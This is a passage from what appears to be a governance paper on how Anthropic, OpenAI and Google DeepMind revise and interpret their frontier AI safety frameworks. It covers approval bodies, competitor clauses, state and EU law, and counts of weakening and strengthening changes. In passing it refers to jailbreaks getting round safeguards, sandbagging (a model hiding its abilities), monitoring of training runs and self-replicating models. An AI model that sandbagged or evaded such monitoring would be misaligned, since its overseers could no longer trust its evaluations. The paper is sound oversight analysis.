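| Who proposes | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Not specified | Any of seven officers or groups |
| Who must approve | Board | Chief executive or a delegate | Not specified |
| Who else takes part | Long-Term Benefit Trust (consulted) | Safety Advisory Group (recommends), board (may reverse) | Legal department (runs the process), two board-level bodies (oversight) |
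| Notice before effect | None required | None required | None required |
| Publication of differences | Required by the effective date | Not required, though the 2025 version has a change log | Required within 30 days after a material update |
| Stated reasons | Not required | Not required | Required for material updates |
| Loosening when a competitor acts | Yes, if the board and the Trust approve | Yes, on three conditions | No |

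OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework is the hardest to code. Its "Update and approval process" section lists who may propose an update but names nobody who must approve one. The legal department decides which updates are necessary. Material updates then go to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and to the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary "for oversight". Coders could disagree about whether to record two approving bodies or none. Recording none fits the wording better, because neither body has a stated power to refuse an update.

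Under the Preparedness Framework, the Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes and makes a recommendation, and the chief executive or a delegate decides. The group is not a veto player. The company's leadership appoints its members for one-year terms and can decide without them, and OpenAI says the group does not have the power to "filibuster". An index that counted participants would still rate the framework as more rigid because the group is involved.

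OpenAI's board can reverse the decision, which is a weaker power than approval because the change goes ahead if directors do nothing. Suppose directors think a change would do harm $h$, and they give weight $c$ to the time, conflict and bad publicity involved in overruling the chief executive. If the change needed their approval, they would refuse whenever $h > 0$. If they can only reverse it, they will act only when $h > c$. Small changes therefore get through, and several of them can add up to a large one.

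None of the three documents gives outsiders a chance to object before a new text takes effect. Anthropic must record what has changed. It does not have to give reasons, but it usually gives some. It also posts redlines, which are copies with every change marked, for versions 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3. It has not posted them for versions 2.0 and 3.0, the two broadest revisions, so readers must compare the texts themselves to see exactly what those versions removed.

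Google's phrase "appropriate corporate governance bodies" does not even let a coder count the veto players.

### Is the Long-Term Benefit Trust a veto player?

Formally, the chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer and the board must all agree to a change in Anthropic's policy. The officer is a member of staff, so the officer's veto probably adds no constraint beyond the chief executive's. That leaves two veto players, the chief executive and a majority of the board. A change is valid even if the Trust objects to it.

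But the Trust also chooses directors. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the pseudonymous writer loops (2026) describes a seven-member board, with four members chosen by the Trust, two by common shareholders and one by preferred shareholders. Anthropic plans to list its shares on the stock market, and its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) confirms that the Trust will generally be able to elect and remove a majority of the board.

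A made-up dispute shows when this power can substitute for a veto. The policy requires a report on the risks of Anthropic's models at least every six months. Suppose the chief executive wants to raise the limit to twelve months and the Trust wants to lower it to four. The table gives the core, meaning the range of limits that nobody could overturn, for two possible boards.

| What most directors want | Trust only consulted | Trust's consent required |
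|---|---|---|
| 9 months | 9 to 12 months | 4 to 12 months |
| 4 months, like the Trust | 4 to 12 months | 4 to 12 months |

If most directors want nine months, the present limit of six is outside the core, and the board and the chief executive can lengthen it. Requiring the Trust's consent would prevent that. If most directors agree with the Trust, the limit is already safe without that requirement. Yet adding the requirement would raise a score like Tsebelis's, which adds 0.5 for each body that decides by simple majority, from 0.5 to 1.0 in both cases.

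The Trust is a veto player in practice only if its directors vote as it would. In early October 2026 even that was not enough, because one of the Trust's four seats was vacant. As loops points out, the chief executive breaks ties if he is a director and has no conflict of interest. He could therefore pass a change with the votes of two other directors, even if all three Trust directors voted against it. (The policy requires board approval but doesn't specify the majority needed, so this assumes a simple majority.) If the chief executive votes for his own proposal and every other director votes by coin toss, a change passes 81 percent of the time with the seat empty and 66 percent with it filled.

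The directors might not vote as the Trust would, because the law requires them to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and its public benefit purpose. Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, notes that, according to the filing, the Trust has no authority over daily management or strategy. The Trust influences the company mainly by choosing directors and giving advice.

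The Trust can also remove directors. Anthropic must consult the Trust about a proposed change, so the Trust should learn of it before the vote and could threaten to replace any director who supports it. That threat might be credible against a plan to scrap the policy, but not against a longer reporting interval, because dismissing prominent directors over such a small matter would be absurd. Like OpenAI's board, the Trust can probably stop large changes but not small ones.

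Much depends on what the trustees want. They hold no equity (Anthropic, 2026) and elect their own successors, which makes it easier for them to disagree with management. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the Trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". If he is right, the trustees may have no strong views about capability thresholds, and the chief executive's position would absorb theirs on the questions that matter most here.

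The Trust's power has also grown, while its role in the policy has remained mostly advisory. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes an original plan in which the Trust began by electing one of five directors. Consulting the Trust was little more than a courtesy at that stage, but a company takes a risk when it ignores a body that chooses most of its directors. A coder who read only the change clause would miss this difference.

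### Who can overrule the Trust

Other people can change the Trust itself, though accounts differ on how. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a forum post from before the planned listing, quotes Anthropic's statement that large enough majorities of stockholders can alter the Trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. Fortune (2026) called the investors' power a "kill switch". loops found no such mechanism in the company's certificate of incorporation, which requires the Trust's agreement to convert its special shares. The mechanism is presumably in the trust agreement, which was not public.

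The listing would shift power towards the founders. A company owned by Anthropic's seven co-founders would hold 50.1 percent of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the directors the Trust does not choose. Mowshowitz reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the Trust. In veto-player terms, this is an alternative route to a weaker policy. If the Trust's directors refused to approve one, the founders and employees could first overrule the Trust.

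That would be a slow and conspicuous way to change a reporting interval, and it matters mainly as a threat. The filing also provides for the Trust's shares disappearing. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, directors would still have to follow the provisions on the company's public benefit purpose even if someone not committed to that purpose acquired the shares. Those provisions are so general that a board could satisfy them under many different safety policies.

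Secrecy makes this difficult to code. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, late October 2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, described the Trust as able to block important decisions but subject to undisclosed rules. A coder can record from public documents that the Trust is consulted and elects most directors, but how securely it holds that power depends on the trust agreement.

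### Vetoes that the board can delete

Under the policy, the Trust can veto decisions that rely heavily on comparisons with rivals, as well as the choice of outside reviewers. It can demand an external review of a risk report. It can also declare that the published version of a report leaves out too much, which makes an external review compulsory if the report covers models that can automate or dramatically accelerate AI research.

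Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy gives the Long-Term Benefit Trust a veto over outside reviewers and a right to be consulted on changes to the policy. Because one clause governs changes to the whole document, the board could remove the veto after only consulting the Trust, and could remove the duty to consult in the same way. Constitution-writers often guard against this by making the amendment clause at least as hard to change as the rest of the text. Japan's constitution does this, so Shinzo Abe needed two thirds of each house even to propose lowering the two-thirds requirement.

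Many of Anthropic's specific promises are in documents that are easier to change than the policy. The policy requires a Frontier Safety Roadmap but does not specify who must approve new goals. Anthropic promises only to "strive to avoid" lowering a goal simply because the company cannot meet it. However, Anthropic keeps a good record of changes. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* preserves the full text of former goals, including one on finding weaknesses in Anthropic's own safeguards, which the company completed in October 2026, almost three months early.

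Risk reports are even less rigid. Anthropic must either follow the safeguards a report describes or disclose noteworthy deviations, generally in a later report, so it can in effect change its practice first and disclose the change afterwards. It should make "a strong attempt" to ensure that lasting changes do not significantly increase risk, but no veto player has to agree to them.

A score based on the policy's change clause would therefore overstate how rigid the safeguards themselves are. If a constitution guaranteed every citizen a pension but let a minister set the amount, coders would have to decide whether to measure how hard it is to abolish pensions or to cut them. Coders face the same choice constantly with AI frameworks, which require adequate safeguards but let the company decide what is adequate.

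### Clauses about competitors

A developer may fear that rivals will release similar models with weaker safeguards, so that its own restraint costs it money without making anyone safer. Some frameworks therefore let the requirements vary with what competitors do. Using such a clause is an informal change, so it does not appear in a count of revisions.

The Preparedness Framework lets OpenAI reduce the safeguards it requires in an area of capability if it can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has released, without comparable safeguards, a model with High or Critical capability in that area. OpenAI must judge that the reduction does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and it must acknowledge the change publicly. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and share information to show that they are.

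If $s_j$ is the strength of rival $j$'s safeguards, the last condition allows OpenAI to reduce its own safeguards $s$ as long as

$$s > \min_j s_j,$$

where the minimum is over rivals that meet the clause's conditions. The clause cannot by itself cause an endless race to the bottom, because OpenAI has to stay above somebody. But the least careful qualifying rival sets the floor, however careful the others are. The condition about overall risk is the main protection against this, and OpenAI makes that judgment itself.

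An appendix to Anthropic's policy commits the company, in certain circumstances, to something like what it recommends to the industry. These commitments apply to models that cross the threshold for automating or dramatically accelerating AI research. Anthropic declared in November that it had met this threshold.

If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it must have a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and must delay development and deployment if necessary. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it must match or exceed their overall risk reduction, delaying if necessary. If a competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, Anthropic must make a significant effort to match it, but need not delay development or deployment.

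These rules differ most when nobody knows what rivals are doing. OpenAI's stricter requirements stay in force until it can confirm that a rival is careless, while Anthropic's stricter commitments start only when it has good evidence that it is ahead or that every relevant rival is careful. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell. A single careless competitor at the frontier could plausibly exist, and would be enough to switch off both commitments that can require a delay.

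The contrast is less sharp in practice than on paper. Anthropic can still pause voluntarily. If it relies on comparisons with competitors while industry-wide risk is high, its risk report must compare its models and safeguards with theirs, explain how the comparison affected the decision, and describe what the company did to encourage regulation. OpenAI's clause does not require its board to approve a reduction in advance.

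Anthropic already had competitor clauses before the 2026 rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post giving a personal view of the rewrite, an Anthropic employee notes that earlier versions warned that the company might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. The employee accepts that it was still easy to get the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast".

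Google's clause is broader than OpenAI's because Google may match its rivals' security, whereas OpenAI must remain more protective than the rival. Meta's 2025 *Frontier AI Framework* made its top risk threshold depend on competitors' models. A model reached the top level only if it would "uniquely enable" one of the catastrophic scenarios on Meta's list. If a rival had already released a model that could do the same, Meta's model would not reach that level, and Meta would not have to invoke or announce an exception.

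### What the law requires

California's Senate Bill 53 applies most of its framework rules to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations. Such a developer must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new text and a justification. The statute does not require outside approval for the change or prohibit changes that weaken the framework.

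The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation from a developer that fails to follow its own framework. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, so the maximum penalty for one violation equals about eight minutes of revenue. The publicity could do more damage than the fine. The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about compliance, except for reasonable statements made in good faith.

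These duties may not apply to the best-known safety policies. OpenAI designated its Frontier Governance Framework, not its Preparedness Framework, as its framework under California's SB 53. Anthropic describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary and says that separate documents cover its compliance with laws such as SB 53. A company that weakens its best-known policy may therefore not have to publish a justification under SB 53.

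The difference matters at OpenAI because the two documents contain different promises. In biology and cyberattacks, the top tiers of the newer Frontier Governance Framework describe nearly the same abilities as the Preparedness Framework's Critical thresholds, but they do not require a halt to development. The newer document does cover smaller disasters, starting at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. It also refers to the Preparedness Framework for details of how OpenAI decides on deployment, so a lawyer could argue that parts of the older document count too. A false public statement about how OpenAI manages catastrophic risk could break the law whichever document it concerned.

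New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, largely follows the California model. Its fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The bill that the legislature passed in 2025 would also have prohibited developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final law dropped that prohibition.

Illinois's SB 315 adds independent annual audits from 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster. An audit makes a breach harder to hide. It can also help reveal informal change, because an outsider compares the company's reading of its rules with the text. But an auditor who checks compliance with a framework has to accept whatever framework the company has adopted.

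In Europe, developers can sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused. Signatories that update their framework must explain how and why in a changelog, and must give the European AI Office the unredacted new version within five business days of confirming it. The office receives the update sooner than California requires developers to publish one, and may see more of it than the public would, but developers don't need the office's permission to make the change.

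Signatories to the Code commit to going ahead with a model only if they determine that its systemic risks are acceptable. They write the criteria for acceptable risk themselves, which resembles the American approach, but the European Commission has stronger powers to enforce the commitment. Under the AI Act, it can impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company that earned Anthropic's third-quarter revenue in all four quarters, 3 percent would be about $2 billion. The Commission can also order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

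### Raising the cost of a change or blocking it

Suppose a framework prohibits a release that a company wants to make. Obeying would cost it $B$ in lost business. Breaking the rule would cost $qF$, where $q$ is the probability of being caught and $F$ is the penalty, including damage to its reputation. Changing the rule first would cost $A$, which covers the internal approvals, the published justification and any criticism. If the company cares only about cost, the rule costs it

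$$\min(B,\ qF,\ A).$$

Suppose obeying a rule would cost a company $50 million, breaking it $5 million and changing it $10 million. The company would break the rule. If audits and heavier fines raised the expected cost of a breach to $100 million, the company would change the rule instead and still go ahead with the release. Making breaches more expensive leads the company to obey only if changing the rule also costs more than obeying it.

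Having to publish and justify changes raises $A$, but how much depends on who reads the justification. A company that customers, employees and regulators watch closely may find it very hard to explain frankly why it weakened a safeguard, while one with less attentive readers can publish a short explanation with little consequence. The developer also decides, at least at first, whether a change is material enough to need a justification, so it may be able to make a series of small changes with almost no difficulty.

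If a rule blocks a change, a company cannot get around it by paying a fine. Anthropic's requirement that its board approve changes is such a rule, though an internal one. Neither California's law nor the European Code gives anyone outside a company a comparable veto over the text of its framework. The European Commission comes closest, since it can block the release that a weaker framework was meant to permit.

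In other areas, outsiders can veto some changes that AI companies want to make. In October 2025, OpenAI reached an agreement with state attorneys general about its corporate structure. A critic quoted in Fortune expects that OpenAI might ask them to modify the agreement if the structure makes a stock market listing difficult. OpenAI would need their consent to change it, whereas it can rewrite its safety frameworks alone.

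## The record of revisions to AI safety frameworks

Developers have used their freedom to rewrite their frameworks at very different rates. Anthropic's changelog has nine versions of the Responsible Scaling Policy, dated from September 19, 2023 to July 8, 2026. That makes eight revisions in 1,023 days, or

$$\frac{8}{1023/365.25} \approx 2.9 \text{ a year}.$$

Anthropic's revisions became much more frequent after version 3.0 in February 2026. It made four revisions in the first 889 days, including version 3.0, or 1.6 a year. It made four more in the next 134 days, or about 11 a year. If revisions came at random, the chance of so many falling in the later period would be about 0.7 percent, though this figure is too low because the cut-off was chosen after seeing the dates.

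The overall rate also depends on when one stops counting. A period that ends on the day of a revision makes the rate look high, and five more months without a new version would lower it to about 2.5. Counting the years with at least one amendment, as the international constitutional studies do, would not help, because Anthropic revised its policy in 2024, 2025 and 2026 and would get the maximum score of 1.

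### Coding the direction of a change

A weakening revision lets the developer do something the earlier version forbade, or skip something it required. To apply this consistently, let $P_{\text{old}}$ be everything the developer could do without breaking the old text, and $P_{\text{new}}$ everything it could do without breaking the new one. A change is

- weakening if $P_{\text{new}}$ includes conduct that $P_{\text{old}}$ does not,
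- strengthening if $P_{\text{old}}$ includes conduct that $P_{\text{new}}$ does not,
- mixed if both are true, and neutral if neither is.

This rule is only about what the text permits. A weakening can be sensible, and a strengthening can be a waste of effort.

The table applies the rule to the 34 changes that Anthropic describes. The changelog lists the changes in every revision except version 3.0, for which it only links to Anthropic's announcement, so the four changes for that version are the main ones announced there.

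| Version | Date | Weakening | Strengthening | Mixed or disputed | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | October 15, 2024 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 2.1 | March 31, 2025 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 2.2 | May 14, 2025 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3.0 | February 24, 2026 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 3.1 | April 2, 2026 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 3.2 | April 29, 2026 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 3.3 | May 26, 2026 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 3.4 | July 8, 2026 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
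| Total | | 9 | 12 | 8 | 5 |

Some of these changes are easy to code. Version 2.0 lengthened the interval between full rounds of testing from three months to six, a weakening, and added a threshold for models that speed up AI research, a strengthening. It also turned the threshold for models that can copy themselves and survive on their own into a "checkpoint", so that reaching it required more testing and faster preparation instead of stricter safeguards.

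Other changes in version 2.0 replaced specific requirements with general ones. The first version required Anthropic to use 1 percent of a model's training compute to draw out its abilities, and to leave a sixfold safety buffer below each threshold. The second required it to match the effort a real attacker would make. Anthropic could now use less than 1 percent, but a real attacker might well use more, so the change could either loosen or tighten the requirement. Changes of this kind are common in these documents and are the main reason two coders could disagree.

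### Hard cases

Version 2.2 changed one footnote, about Anthropic's AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) security. The footnote had exempted the company from protecting its models against "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", and the new version extended the exemption to any sophisticated insider and any insider working for a state. Anthropic explained that the main danger from these models was large numbers of people using them without safeguards. It said a jailbreak (a prompt that gets round a model's safeguards) was more likely to cause this than theft, and that few employees could steal a model anyway.

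This may well be right, but it would only make the weakening harmless. The change still counts as a weakening under the rule because it ended Anthropic's obligation to guard against some people.

Version 2.1 is harder to code because Anthropic's two descriptions of it differ. According to Anthropic's web page on the policy, the revision added a threshold for biological and other weapons, split an existing threshold in two, and committed the company to reconsidering its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. According to the changelog inside the policy, Anthropic also dropped a commitment to have the tests for each safety level defined by the time it developed models at the level below. A coder who used only the web page would find no weakening.

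In version 3.2, Anthropic gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request external reviews and approve the reviewers, and promised it regular briefings. Anthropic can no longer hire a reviewer whom the Trust opposes, so version 3.2 is the one revision that only strengthens the policy, though arguably it doesn't limit what the company does with its models. The change had little practical effect at first, because Anthropic had said in February that none of its models yet required an external review. The Trust's veto over reviewers became more important in November, with no change in its wording, when the company declared that it had met its threshold for automated research. A heavily redacted report on a model that meets this threshold would require an external review.

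Version 3.3 of Anthropic's framework made the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons harder to meet in one respect and easier in another. In version 3.0, a model reached the threshold if it could "significantly help" a moderately well-funded team with expert support to make a weapon far more destructive than COVID-19. Version 3.3 instead requires that the model be able to stand in for one of a few hundred world-leading specialists, but the weapon only has to be comparable to COVID-19 or worse. A model that makes experts somewhat faster might therefore no longer meet the threshold, while one that replaces a specialist in making a weapon about as deadly as COVID-19 now would.

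Version 3.4 of Anthropic's framework contains almost every kind of revision, including two that weaken it. Anthropic used to share unredacted risk reports with all staff who had regular clearance, and now has to share them with at least 200 employees. The reports may also now describe the company's models as they stood up to 30 days before publication. Anthropic explains that some information is too sensitive to share across a growing workforce, and that a fixed date allows more thorough work.

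The same revision requires Anthropic to disclose whenever it redacts something from a public report. This strengthens the framework, although the company's previous report had already met the new requirement. Version 3.4 also lets several outside reviewers each examine a different part of a report. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but it weakens the framework if the old text required one reviewer to see everything. The last of the five changes is a second adjustment to the automated research threshold, which Anthropic had already clarified in version 3.1.

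### Versions, clauses and importance

When each revision is classified as a whole, five of Anthropic's eight are mixed, one weakened the framework, one strengthened it and one is disputed. This classification is accurate but nearly useless, because any large revision is likely to contain changes in both directions.

When each change is counted separately, strengthenings outnumber weakenings by 12 to 9, and the policy seems to have become slightly stricter since 2023. But if a second coder counted all eight mixed or disputed changes as weakenings, weakenings would outnumber strengthenings by 17 to 12. The count also depends on how Anthropic divides up its own revisions. The company listed the changes in version 2.0 under eleven headings but gave no such list for version 3.0, which changed far more. A developer could therefore score well on this measure by itemising its improvements and describing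 its weakenings in a single paragraph.

Weighting each change by its importance addresses this, in principle. Let $d_i$ be −1 for a weakening, 1 for a strengthening and 0 otherwise, and let $w_i$ be the importance of the change. The direction of a revision is then

$$D = \frac{\sum_i w_i d_i}{\sum_i w_i},$$

which runs from −1 to 1. In version 3.0, Anthropic ended its commitment to keep risks acceptable whatever other developers did. It also introduced three new duties: a published roadmap of safety goals, regular risk reports, and external review in some circumstances. If each new duty has a weight of 1 and the old commitment has a weight of $w$, then

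$$D = \frac{3-w}{3+w}.$$

Almost all disagreement about version 3.0 is about $w$, the weight of the old commitment relative to each of the three duties. With equal weights, version 3.0 scores 0.5 and looks like a clear improvement. It scores zero if the old commitment was worth as much as the three duties together, and −0.54 if it was worth ten times as much as each of them.

Tsebelis grades amendments as fundamental, significant or insignificant. Applied roughly to Anthropic's framework, his criteria would make version 3.0 fundamental, version 2.0 probably significant, and most of the other revisions insignificant. That is one fundamental revision in 2.8 years, or 0.36 a year, compared with an average of 0.04 for democracies. These grades reflect how much of the document a change transforms. One could also grade a change by how soon the old rule would have made a difference. By that standard,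 the 2025 footnote matters more than its size suggests, because the safeguards it described came into use that same month, while the safeguards that version 3.0 abandoned were for models Anthropic did not yet think it had.

The number of revisions also depends on how precise a framework is. Version 3.0 made much of Anthropic's policy vaguer. Anthropic replaced lists of required controls for future models with a call for strong arguments that the risks are low, because it had found such lists "overly rigid". Revisions then became more frequent, although a vaguer document might be expected to need fewer. Three of the four later revisions adjusted the definition of a threshold, one of the few parts still precise enough to need correcting. A developer whose thresholds were as vague as its safeguards would have had less to correct, so its low revision rate would not be evidence of a good framework.

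### The argument over version 3.0

Anthropic defends the rewrite by comparing what it hoped for in 2023 with what happened. It had expected the policy to push its staff to build better safeguards, and thinks it did. To meet the ASL-3 standard, it developed classifiers, programs that check what users ask and what the model answers, and it put the whole standard into effect in May 2025 at a reasonable cost. It also credits its policy with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar policies within months.

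The thresholds worked less well. Anthropic had hoped that a model crossing one would provide clear evidence to persuade governments and other companies to act. Instead, its models entered what it calls a "zone of ambiguity". They passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such a trial ends.

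Governments moved more slowly than Anthropic had hoped, and some of the safeguards for the most capable models might be impossible for a single company to implement. Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which judged that security able to stop the most capable states was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

Anthropic says it could have kept the old structure and written requirements for ASL-4 and ASL-5 that were easy to meet, but rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy. In a coding of revisions, even weak requirements would have counted as a strengthening, because Anthropic had left those levels largely undefined, while the open rewrite counts as a weakening. Scoring revisions this way would give developers a reason to add weak requirements rather than rewrite their policies openly.

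The main difficulty with this defence is that Anthropic had foreseen the problem. By its own account, when it wrote the first policy it recognised that it would probably be unable to meet some of the later requirements alone, and it hoped that governments would be coordinating by then. Version 2.0, issued a year later, still described the company as maintaining its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. A reader could fairly have taken this as a promise to stop if the safeguards were not ready. The purpose of such a promise is to hold the company to a decision that competition will later make unattractive, yet Anthropic gives competition as its reason for withdrawing it.

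In his personal defence of the rewrite, Holden Karnofsky, an Anthropic employee, relies on the old policy's warnings about rivals. If those warnings count as exceptions, $P_{\text{old}}$ already included some of what version 3.0 permits, and the weakening is smaller than it looks. The new policy is still weaker, because Anthropic would previously have had to invoke the exception in a particular case and defend it, and it no longer has to.

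GovAI cautiously prefers honesty to commitments that a company will not keep. That preference supports version 3.0 if Anthropic would have abandoned the old commitment the first time keeping it was costly, because the revision then removed only a false impression. But if Anthropic would have paused, version 3.0 removed a real restraint. Anthropic's record with ASL-3 is only weak evidence that it would have paused, because the company itself described those safeguards as affordable.

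### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and the second in April 2025. By August 2026, when it announced another rewrite, it had made one revision in about 2.7 years, or 0.4 a year. A low revision rate does not necessarily mean high rigidity. OpenAI's rate is roughly a seventh of Anthropic's, even though OpenAI's chief executive can approve a change without the board and Anthropic's cannot.

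That single revision contained a great deal. In OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company promised a sharper focus and stronger requirements for reducing risks. Zach Stein-Perlman's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* (2025) compares the two texts in detail and finds changes in both directions:

| Weakening | Strengthening |
|---|---|
| Persuasion is no longer a tracked risk | Safeguards now cover misaligned models used inside the company |
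| Nuclear and radiological risks move to a lower research tier | The research tier adds sandbagging, in which a model hides its abilities |
| OpenAI need not test versions fine-tuned for misuse | Testing explicitly covers some agents used only internally |
| Outside audits happen only if OpenAI thinks them warranted | |

People who follow these documents closely disagree even about whether OpenAI should have removed persuasion from its framework. OpenAI argued that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm. Stein-Perlman agrees with the removal, though he has some concern about models that manipulate or deceive. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, finds OpenAI's argument entirely unconvincing and reports that OpenAI's own model o3 recommended restoring persuasion at least to the research tier. The direction of the change is clear despite this disagreement, which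 is some evidence that coders could agree on a revision's direction even when they disagree about its merit.

The changes to audits and fine-tuned tests raise a different problem because, according to Stein-Perlman, OpenAI had never followed either commitment. He calls the new wording on audits weaker but more honest. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher quoted in Fortune (2025), was glad overall that the company had updated the framework, but he objected to the loss of the fine-tuned tests and accused OpenAI of "quietly reducing its safety commitments".

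In both cases the text became weaker while the company's conduct stayed the same. Anthropic's first revision partly fits this pattern. In its October 2024 compliance review, the company listed four lapses, and it then changed or clarified the rule in three of them. In one case its tests had not been designed to establish the sixfold buffer, and the new policy dropped the buffer. Deleting a rule that the company was already ignoring reduces what it has promised without reducing how much it was constrained in practice. Coders should therefore record whether the developer was following a rule when it removed the rule.

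One more change cannot be coded at all. Under its first framework, OpenAI could release a model only if its risk was medium or lower after safeguards. Under the second, it can release a model with High capabilities if the safeguards are good enough. The two rules may allow much the same releases, although the second sounds looser. The first framework measured the risk after safeguards by repeating the capability tests on the protected model. Stein-Perlman considers that method badly confused, because a model can refuse every direct question in a test and still be jailbroken.

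On August 18, 2026, OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it would "evolve" the framework to bring its monitoring, alignment and security safeguards together across training and deployment. It had already changed its practice by requiring monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involved tools and a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI estimated that this would add about 20 percent to the cost of the monitored runs. If the monitoring raised an alarm and staff could not rule out a real problem within 30 minutes, OpenAI expected them to pause the work.

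These are demanding requirements, and a count of the framework's versions would miss them. They also have no amendment procedure that outsiders can see, so OpenAI could relax them as informally as it adopted them. An assessment quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) shows that OpenAI was still judging its new models against the framework's High and Critical thresholds in November. That month it also published *Managing frontier AI risk*, an account of its safeguards from research to release. In May it had introduced the Frontier Governance Framework as an application of the older framework to new laws (OpenAI, 2026). Coders therefore have several texts that could count as part of OpenAI's framework, and the revision rate depends on which ones they include.

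Google DeepMind's record lies between the other two. The company introduced its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024 and issued new versions in February 2025, September 2025 and 2026, a rate of about 1.2 a year up to December 2026. The September 2025 version added a threshold for harmful manipulation, five months after OpenAI stopped tracking the closely related risk of persuasion. Counting each company's revisions would not reveal that they had moved in opposite directions on this subject.

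### Revisions shortly before a rule would apply

A revision deserves more suspicion if it comes just before the old rule would have required the developer to give something up. Several revisions have come at such times.

| Revision | What changed | What was happening |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 2.1, March 31, 2025 | Dropped the duty to define the next level's tests | First use of ASL-3 safeguards 52 days later |
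| OpenAI 2, April 15, 2025 | Dropped persuasion and some tests | Release of the model o3 a day later |
| Anthropic 2.2, May 14, 2025 | Excluded more insiders from ASL-3 security | First use of ASL-3 safeguards 8 days later |
| Anthropic 3.0, February 24, 2026 | Ended unilateral commitments | Growing doubt about a research threshold |
| OpenAI rewrite, announced August 18, 2026 | No new text at the time | Possible Critical model announced 11 days earlier |

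The footnote change in version 2.2 has the most striking timing. Anthropic made it in the eight days before May 22, 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 and first applied its ASL-3 safeguards. If Anthropic had chosen the date at random from the 889 days before version 3.0, the chance of it falling in those eight days would have been under 1 percent.

The approaching release almost certainly prompted the change, but the timing does not show why. Anthropic may have found that it could not meet the old standard in time. Or its staff may have read the wording closely for the first time because they were about to apply it, and found a requirement that made little sense. Both explanations fit the date. Choosing between them requires knowing whether Anthropic's security already met the old standard on May 13, but the changelog only gives reasons why the old standard was unnecessary.

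Version 2.1 can be read in the same two ways. It removed a commitment to define the tests for ASL-4 by the time Anthropic had a model at ASL-3. Anthropic said it did this because thresholds do not come in neat levels. Less than a year later, it argued for version 3.0 partly on the grounds that the higher levels were still largely undefined.

Anthropic describes version 3.0 as a restructuring "before we reach these higher levels". That is accurate for ASL-4 and ASL-5, but the company was close to a lower threshold. Two weeks earlier, on February 10, it had judged that Claude Opus 4.6 did not reach the level of automated research it called AI R&D-4, while admitting that this was increasingly difficult to rule out with confidence. Reaching that level would have obliged Anthropic to identify the main risks from a misaligned model and explain how it had dealt with them. It had already chosen to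 write such a report for Opus 4.6, so it probably didn't rewrite the framework to escape this duty. It more likely did so because more demanding duties were approaching, which is roughly the reason it gives.

By contrast, OpenAI applied its existing framework to its model Astra before replacing it. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced on August 7 that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra and that it would change the framework. It held back its largest training run until August 28, classified Astra as Critical under the existing rules on September 1, and released it on September 3 after concluding that the safeguards were sufficient, as it explained in its *Safety overview* (2026). The old framework therefore constrained OpenAI in practice, and the delays were a real burden. This is more informative about rigidity than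 the date of the next version, although it doesn't show how strictly OpenAI read the rules.

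## How developers read and apply their own thresholds

A capability threshold takes effect only when someone decides that a model has reached it, and developers make that decision themselves. They can change what a threshold requires without amending its text by interpreting it strictly or loosely, much as Shinzo Abe's cabinet reinterpreted Article 9 of Japan's constitution. Researchers can compare these decisions by recording, for each one, what the text required, what the evidence showed, who decided, whether an outsider agreed and what the developer then did.

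### Four departures in 2024

In its October 2024 compliance review, Anthropic compared its conduct with the first version of its policy and found four departures.

| Rule | What happened | What Anthropic did next |
|---|---|---|
| Full tests every three months | It finished one round three days late | Clarified the interval and extended it to six months |
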